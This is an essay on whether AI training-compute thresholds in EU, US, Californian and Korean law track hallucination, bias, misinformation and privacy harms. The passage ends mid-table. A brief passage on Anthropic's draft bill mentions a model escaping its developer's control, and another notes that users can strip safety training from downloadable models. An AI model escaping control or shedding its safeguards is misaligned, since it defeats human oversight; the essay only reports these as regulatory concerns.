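# Do compute thresholds track harm? Bias, misinformation, privacy breaches and hallucination in AI models of every size

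## Training compute, risk and the four harms

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or policy treats an AI model differently. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and American rules have used 10^26. The reasoning is that models trained with more computation are usually more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage. Critics, including the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, reply that a threshold measures size rather than harm, because models far below it also produce falsehoods, treat social groups unequally, supply material for misinformation and leak personal data. Whether they are right depends on how each of these harms changes as models grow, and on which meaning of "grow" is used.

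### What training compute counts

The models at issue are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which they or others can then adapt to many tasks. (EU law's near-equivalent term is "general-purpose AI model".) A language model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed pattern of calculations. To set the parameters, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run them through the model, which predicts the next token at each point. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training on enough tokens (now trillions), the model can write, translate and answer questions.

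Developers call that long run pre-training. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour, using examples of instructions carried out well and feedback on which answers people prefer. Meta's Llama Team includes its safety measures for the model in this second stage, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends such thresholds as a first filter, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

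A simple formula gives a good estimate of the total for a language model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of 6 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working back from the error to the corrections takes about four more, because the algorithm has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results inside the model. The formula ignores attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, which typically took under 10 percent of the compute in the models that Brown and colleagues analysed.

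GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 8 billion parameters and saw about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

Both are well under 10^25. GPT-3 would have needed about 32 times as much compute to reach that line, and Llama 3 8B about 14 times as much. In hardware terms, GPT-3's total is a week's work for some 1,700 A100s at full speed, and 10^25 is a week's work for about 53,000. (Real training runs get perhaps 20 to 60 percent of full speed, so the true numbers of chips are higher.)

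The two results also show why "size" is ambiguous. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice the compute to train, because Meta trained it on fifty times as much text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly equal training compute for two older language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, although Gopher has four times the parameters.

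| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in all | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |
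| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

The figures for Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Counting all 400 billion parameters would put it at about 4 × 10^25, above the European threshold instead of below it.

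Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested the short formula on Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper. A detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 percent less. That difference hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten or a thousand.

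Post-training compute is harder to count. Erben and colleagues estimate that training on example answers added only about 1 percent to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but they put post-training at roughly 20 percent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason in steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an algorithm rewards the good ones, also requires a different calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) starts with the usual six operations per parameter and token and adds those for generating the answers and running a reference model over them, for a total of about ten.

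### From compute to harm

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This is the usual definition in safety engineering, and the EU AI Act uses essentially the same one, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training compute is neither, so it can only be an easily measured proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. The proxy depends on the links from compute to capability, from capability to use, and from use to harm.

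The link from compute to capability is the best documented. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, so regularly that researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring better performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 69, 84 and 87 percent. The largest model used about fifty times the compute of the smallest and scored 18 points higher, with most of that gain coming below the 10^25 threshold.

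But Erben and colleagues write that compute predicts average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single task. They cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. The capabilities that bear on the four harms, such as getting a biography right or treating two similar job applicants alike, seem more like single tasks than like the average, so compute probably does not predict them as well as it predicts loss.

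The formula for training compute also leaves out computation at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that recent gains have come increasingly from this extra computation and from post-training.

The connection between capability and use is looser still. Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. That seems right as a tendency, but price and convenience matter too. Anyone can download Llama 3 8B, and a company with a narrow task may prefer it because it is cheap to run. Users sometimes cannot tell what size of model they are using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes behind one chat window.

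A model's effect on people depends on where it is used. A biased ranking matters little in a classroom exercise, but it can harm applicants when a hiring department uses it. Heim and Koessler add factors outside the model, such as the number of malicious actors and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the correlations linking the two is perfect.

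Heim and Koessler also raise a complication that matters a great deal for hallucination and bias. As models become more capable, they fail less often, but the stakes of each failure rise because more people depend on them. Take a hypothetical small model that answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 10 percent wrong, and a large one that answers 10 million and gets 2 percent wrong. The large model's error rate is one-fifth of the small model's, but it gives 200 times as many false answers (200,000 a day against 1,000). Heim and Koessler think it is impossible to say which tendency outweighs the other in reality, because the data are lacking.

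### The four harms

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A model asked for a court decision on tenancy law may give the parties, date and file number of a case that does not exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts agree that general-purpose systems cannot yet avoid false statements with very high reliability.

Bias means systematic differences in a model's output that disadvantage or stereotype a social group. For example, if an employer uses a model to rank pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name, the model is biased if it consistently ranks names common in one ethnic group lower. A single odd ranking would not prove bias, and biased output may contain no false statements.

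Misinformation is false or misleading content in circulation, and disinformation is misinformation spread deliberately. A model can supply the content. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 and smaller versions of it write short news articles for real headlines, mixed them with genuine articles and asked people to tell which were which. People did worse as the models got larger. The articles were used only in an experiment, so they didn't mislead the public, but they could have if a website had published them under a reporter's name.

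The last harm is the data protection breach, which means handling information about an identifiable person in a way that the law forbids. With foundation models, a breach often begins with memorization, when a model stores training text in a form it can reproduce. For example, the training text might include a phone number from an old club website, which the model might reveal to a stranger years later. Meta's engineers filtered out websites likely to hold large amounts of personal information before training Llama 3, but one phone number on an otherwise harmless page could easily get past such a filter.

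A single sentence can involve several of these harms. Suppose a user asks about a local councillor and the model falsely answers that she has a conviction for fraud. The answer is a hallucination, because the falsehood originates in the model. Because it is about a named person, it may also breach European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. If the user posts it and neighbours pass it on, it becomes misinformation. If the model invents convictions more often for people with foreign-sounding names, it is also biased.

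These harms can also occur separately. The phone number in the earlier example was correct, so the breach involved no hallucination. There is also no hallucination when a propagandist asks a model for a fake article and gets one, because the model followed its instructions. The harm comes from what the propagandist does with the article. Researchers can therefore test a model for hallucination or memorization by itself in a laboratory, but to study misinformation they have to look at audiences and at how content spreads.

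### Three meanings of "independent of scale"

Calling a harm "independent of scale" can mean that it occurs in models of every size, that it does not grow with size, or that size does not cause it. People confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that a harm occurs at every size, because a few examples from small models are enough. By itself, though, this does not show whether larger models cause more of that harm. Heim and Koessler concede that some risks, including privacy infringements, "arise regardless of their amount of training compute". That could be true if the risk were the same for all models, or if it were present in small models and far worse in large ones.

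To show that a harm does not grow with size, researchers have to measure it across models, preferably a family that one developer trained in one way. The GPT-3 family is a good example because its eight models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, were all trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute rises about 1,400-fold from the smallest to the largest, but the largest is still a factor of 32 below the 10^25 threshold, and a trend below the threshold may not continue above it. Researchers also have to specify which measure of harm they are testing for growth. The share of false answers can fall while their total number rises, as in the invented example above, so a critic and a defender of thresholds could each correctly cite a different figure.

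The claim that size does not cause the harm is the hardest to test, because so much else changes along with size. Larger models have often seen more text, and their developers may put more work into post-training. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than was compute-optimal, then used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve them during post-training. If Llama 3 8B does well on a test of harm, the result may be partly due to computation that is not counted in its own total. Size may also make a harm worse while post-training suppresses it, so that the measured harm does not change with size.

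A compute threshold can work even if compute doesn't cause harm, as long as harm rises with compute. If large models did more harm only because more people use them, a threshold would still pick out roughly the right models, at least until a small one became popular. The case for a threshold therefore depends mostly on whether harm grows with compute. Whether compute causes the harm affects how long the threshold will remain a good proxy and what would actually reduce the harm. Each claim has to be checked separately against the evidence on hallucination, bias, misinformation and personal data, since the evidence on a single harm may support one claim and contradict another.

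## How compute thresholds work in law

European law uses two thresholds for training compute. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates text or images normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) has to document it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The higher threshold is in the AI Act's *Article 51*. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but they still matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and will follow its own reading of it.

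### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A developer cannot easily check its model against that definition, so the Commission added an indicative test. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP probably qualifies if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

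The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose in the rare case that it can do many different tasks well.

To choose the number, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each, and the estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. One model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, while another with only 600 million exceeded it because its developer had used eleven times as much text. All the models in the previous section's table except Llama 3.1 405B fall between the two thresholds.

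### What counts towards 10^25

For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The count for 10^25 generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, post-training and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A provider that merges existing models has to add up the compute used for each of them.

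Providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the training of the parent model in distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

That last exclusion can make a large difference. Suppose a company gets a model with 400 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens of text, which it keeps private, and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter and token, and training takes six:

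2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

The cumulative total is about 8.5 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold, no matter how much compute the company spent on the large model. If the company had discarded nine of every ten texts, the total would have been about 8 × 10^24, close to the threshold. The small model also falls short on the 10^23 test, which counts only its own training run. The test would therefore suggest that the model is not general-purpose, although a model that has learned from a much stronger one might well be good at many tasks.

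Providers can estimate compute from the model's design, with the formula C = 6 × N × D, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, top speed and average utilisation. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was slightly above 10^25.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

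A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model has passed 10^25 FLOP or the provider knows that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep tracking compute, since post-training may push the total above the threshold later.

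The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The most promising way is to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the underlying risk, and the safeguards are part of the provider's duties.

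Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the standard changes as models improve, even if the compute threshold stays the same. The Commission writes that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 was near the frontier, but an equally capable one released today would be far behind it. The newer model should therefore have a much better chance of getting out of the systemic-risk category.

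The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of users as well as technical measures. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. The provider therefore has to show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the category, while the Commission has to show that a model below it does.

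Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, it uses a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. The company's duties as provider cover only the modification, unless the original model was in the systemic-risk category, in which case the company takes on all the duties of that category.

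The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. This seems a weakness in the threshold, because about 2 percent more compute greatly improved the mathematics score of a small model described by Erben and colleagues.

### What each category of provider has to do

The Act's extra duties for systemic-risk models come on top of those for all general-purpose models.

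| Duty | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for regulators on request | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
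| Notification of the Commission | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

The open-source exemptions apply only if the provider publishes the model's parameters and lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that requires special permission once a product has a certain number of users does not qualify. Meta's Llama 3 licence has such a clause, so the smaller Llama 3 models are probably not exempt, even though anyone can download them.

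Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for systemic-risk models, though providers of other models may adopt it. Companies that don't sign the code should expect closer scrutiny, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

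The provider of a typical 8-billion-parameter model therefore has to describe how it trained and tested the model, but these duties do not require it to reduce hallucination, bias or leaks of personal data. The Act requires mitigation only for models in the systemic-risk category, and only of systemic risks, which it ties to the most advanced models. Other laws, including data protection law, apply whether or not a model is in that category.

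### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

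The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties, so the 10^25 threshold already affects what a company has to answer.

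It is hard to count the models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold because many leading developers no longer publish parameter counts or the amount of training text. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, and there must be considerably more by now. Such counts depend on outside estimates, which may be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models could easily still be above 10^25.

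The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation called a delegated act, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does not appear to have done so, since Article 51 still gave 10^25 in September 2026. The Commission could raise the threshold to keep the category to frontier models, or lower it because developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability.

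### Thresholds outside the EU

The first prominent American threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

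In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill with a compute threshold, and asked whether regulation should depend on computation and cost or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes largely the same approach. South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies safety duties at 10^26 operations. The government set that figure by decree, so it can change the figure without a new law.

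| Rule | Compute line | Main consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
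| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety framework and incident reports for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk management across the model's life | In force since January 2026 |

The tenfold gap between Europe's threshold and the others matters because, if Kaplan is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below the line in California, New York and South Korea. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, so the models do not fall below the line because post-training was left out. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26, which is consistent with what Kaplan wrote.

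### The dispute over a federal line

A framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would use the European compute threshold in the United States. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

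In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, quickly attacked the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that the leading models are at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and that large laboratories can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes'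 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Kaplan's figures suggest that a hundredfold gap is too large for most recent Claude models. Sacks has a point about cost, though. The Commission's guidelines rate an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assume that it runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price of computation keeps falling, so a 10^25 line on its own would probably not spare small companies for long. The revenue and spending test in Anthropic's framework would spare them if the final bill kept it.

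Safety advocates had different complaints, mainly about parts of the bill other than the threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The draft would also override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, so the federal threshold would in effect replace theirs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

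The draft's blocking power also does not cover the everyday harms that critics of thresholds have in mind. Stanciuc reports that the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The government could not use this power to block a biased hiring tool, however much compute went into training it, though the draft leaves civil-rights laws in place.

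### The case for compute thresholds

Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, claim that compute is the best available first filter, not that it measures harm. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make a similar case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Both papers rely on the link between compute and capability, but much of their argument is about what regulators can know and when.

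A law that requires testing before release needs a trigger that can be measured before release. User counts and incident records only become available afterwards, and a developer cannot be sure of benchmark results until it has trained the model. Developers plan their compute before training, so the EU can ask for a notification before the main training run. Waiting until a model has ten million users may be too late to prevent a serious accident, and if the developer has published the parameters, nobody can recall every copy.

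Compute is also easy to count and fairly easy to check. A regulator can compare a developer's figure with the number of chips it used and how long they ran, and a cloud company that rented out the chips has its own records. A score for bias or truthfulness depends on which test the regulator chooses, and developers can train their models to do well on it. The rules about synthetic data and distillation complicate the compute count, and a 30 percent margin allows for disputes about models near the threshold. Two engineers with the same records should still arrive at similar totals, while two people asked to judge whether a model is "high-risk" may well disagree.

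Some critics fear that developers will hide large training runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, replies that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is convincing for established companies, but less so for a developer training a model near 10^25 FLOP, which now costs only a small fraction of that amount.

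Another argument for compute thresholds is that they limit the burden on small developers. Without an initial filter, regulators would need another way to choose which models to test, or every new model would have to go through the same evaluations. Transformer argues that testing every model would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no danger. The argument is strong for tests of bioweapon skills, which need specialists and secure facilities. It is weaker for hallucination and bias, since a developer can run a small model through a standard set of questions quickly and cheaply.

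More errors are acceptable in a filter than in a final judgement. Under the two-stage system that Transformer describes, regulators test every model above the line but restrict only those that prove dangerous. The developer of a harmless large model therefore faces only some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous small model is the worse mistake. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 is meant to catch such models, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

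The AI Act differs somewhat from this scheme. Crossing 10^25 triggers security and incident-reporting duties as well as tests, before anyone has found a danger in the particular model. Heim and Koessler would rather use compute to trigger notification and evaluation, then decide from the results what the developer has to fix. The provider's right to rebut the presumption brings the Act closer to their proposal, but only for models well behind the frontier.

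Transformer also concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual images, which need other rules. Defenders and critics therefore agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Examples of biased or untruthful small models count against a threshold if lawmakers also rely on it to deal with those harms, or if attention to the largest models leaves too little for other models. Such examples do not refute the case for using a threshold as a filter to find new dangers at the frontier.

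## The argument that compute does not measure harm

Written out in steps, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A compute threshold sorts models by the number of operations that went into training them.
2. That number matters to a regulator only as a sign of what a model can do.
3. Hallucination, bias, misinformation and data protection breaches occur in models below the threshold.
4. These harms do not reliably increase with training compute.
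5. The threshold therefore does not separate models that cause a lot of these harms from models that cause little.

The claim that compute matters only as a sign of capability has one exception, energy use. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, grants that a compute threshold would make more sense for judging a model's environmental impact.

It is also easy to show that the four harms occur below the compute threshold, but this does not prove that compute fails to measure harm. A speed limit makes sense even though people die in car crashes at 30 kilometres an hour, because crashes at 130 are much more likely to kill. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the harms do not reliably increase with compute, which the critics discuss less than the existence of harmful small models.

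They also argue that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. If they are right, thresholds are flawed even for the dangers that their defenders care about most.

### Wachter's and Hooker's versions

Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, finds the AI Act's two categories of general-purpose AI (GPAI) model unconvincing. She writes that many of the systemic risks "occur in all GPAI models, regardless of their size or computation". The risks she lists include bias, misinformation, privacy breaches and hallucination, along with job losses and the difficulty of explaining a model's output.

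Her example is Aleph Alpha, a German company whose Luminous models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. She cites a September 2023 report in the newspaper *Die Zeit* that Aleph Alpha's AI had produced racist and sexist text. She also cites two well-known papers, from 2021 and 2022, that warned about bias, misinformation and hallucination before GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 was probably the first model above 10^25 FLOP, so researchers were describing these harms when all existing models were below the threshold.

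This shows that the harms occur in smaller models, but not how often Luminous produced such text or whether a model with a hundred times the compute would have done so more or less often. GPT-3.5, which Wachter mentions only in passing, may be a better example for her argument. In 2024 the threshold probably covered GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1 but not GPT-3.5, the version of OpenAI's model that the public could use for free, so a great many people were getting their answers from a model outside the stricter category.

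Hooker (2024), who ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time, relies less on single examples. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Unlike Wachter, she concedes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and more harmful associations, and that they memorize rare items more readily, which makes leaks of private data more likely. She adds that these trends already appear far below 10^25 FLOP.

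If toxicity and memorization grow with scale, as the concession allows, then compute carries some information about them, and the claim that the harms do not rise with compute is wrong in those two cases. The remaining objection is about where to set the threshold. Wachter argues that the harms occur at every size, so it is hard to justify any particular threshold. On Hooker's account, a much lower threshold might work tolerably well for memorization, unless the trend flattens or post-training suppresses memorization in larger models.

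Hooker also describes a mechanism that could explain why the four harms need not rise or fall together. Small models already learn the most frequent patterns in their training data, so the extra capacity of a large model goes mostly towards rare ones. A larger model could therefore plausibly be more accurate about rare facts, such as the date of an obscure treaty, and also more likely to leak private details, such as somebody's phone number.

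Hooker's essay and *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper Google wrote during the AI Act negotiations, contain the same thought experiment. Two developers use the same number of operations to train their models. One checks the data for bias, gives the model safety training and tests it, and the other does none of this. A compute threshold treats the two models alike, although one is much safer.

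This seems right for everyday harms, because much of what a developer can do about them is choose data carefully and train the model to behave well. It is less convincing for a model that anyone can download, since users can undo safety training. Google acknowledges in its paper that some ways of releasing a model may allow people to remove its built-in safety filters.

Hooker adds that people rarely interact with a model on its own. A recruitment tool might use one small model to read CVs, another to summarise them and a third to rank the summaries. Each could be far below any compute threshold, and the bias might come from how they work together. If the summaries leave out foreign qualifications, for instance, the ranking will be skewed even if the third model is fair.

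### The weakening link between compute and capability

Better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. Hooker tracked the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and found that the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. She credits cleaner training data and better post-training, among other things. She also notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion.

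These pairs compare models by parameters, but the law uses compute. Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, against 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B, so a 22-fold difference in parameters shrinks to about fivefold in compute. BLOOM was trained on only 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half as much as Llama 3 8B. Some of the small models' apparent advantage therefore comes from using more training text instead of more parameters, and a compute threshold accounts for that. It does not account for the real progress behind the fivefold gap between Llama and Falcon.

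If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is cautious by recent estimates, then a capability that took 10^25 FLOP will need about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. That is about half the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would by then exclude models as capable as the ones it was written to cover.

This weakens the link over time more than at any one moment. Google accepts in its paper that capability rises with scale when the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and in any given year the leading developers use broadly similar methods. A regulator could probably still use compute to rank this year's models, even if the same number of operations corresponded to a quite different level of capability in 2023.

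Distillation is harder to deal with, because it can transfer capability from a model above the threshold to one below it. Wachter asked in 2024 whether a small model distilled from a large one would inherit the large one's status, and the Commission has since decided that the large model's training does not count toward the small model's compute. The threshold still offers partial protection, because the developer of a large model above it has already had to test for the dangerous skills that the small model could learn. But the small model may not acquire the large model's safeguards along with its skills.

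Training compute leaves out the computation a model does when it is used, which can greatly improve its performance. Hooker cites a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that many techniques of this kind, such as producing many answers and keeping the best, improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would still count as 10^24 under the law, but it might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, or 2 × 10^25, which is above it.

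The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Most tests cap how much computation an agent can use. The institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the cap changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and how fast the most advanced AI seems to be improving. A model's capability then depends partly on how much computation its user is willing to provide.

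Reinforcement learning complicates things further. Kaplan wrote his December article in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan objects that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives some of the figures, using a capability index called AECI:

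| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
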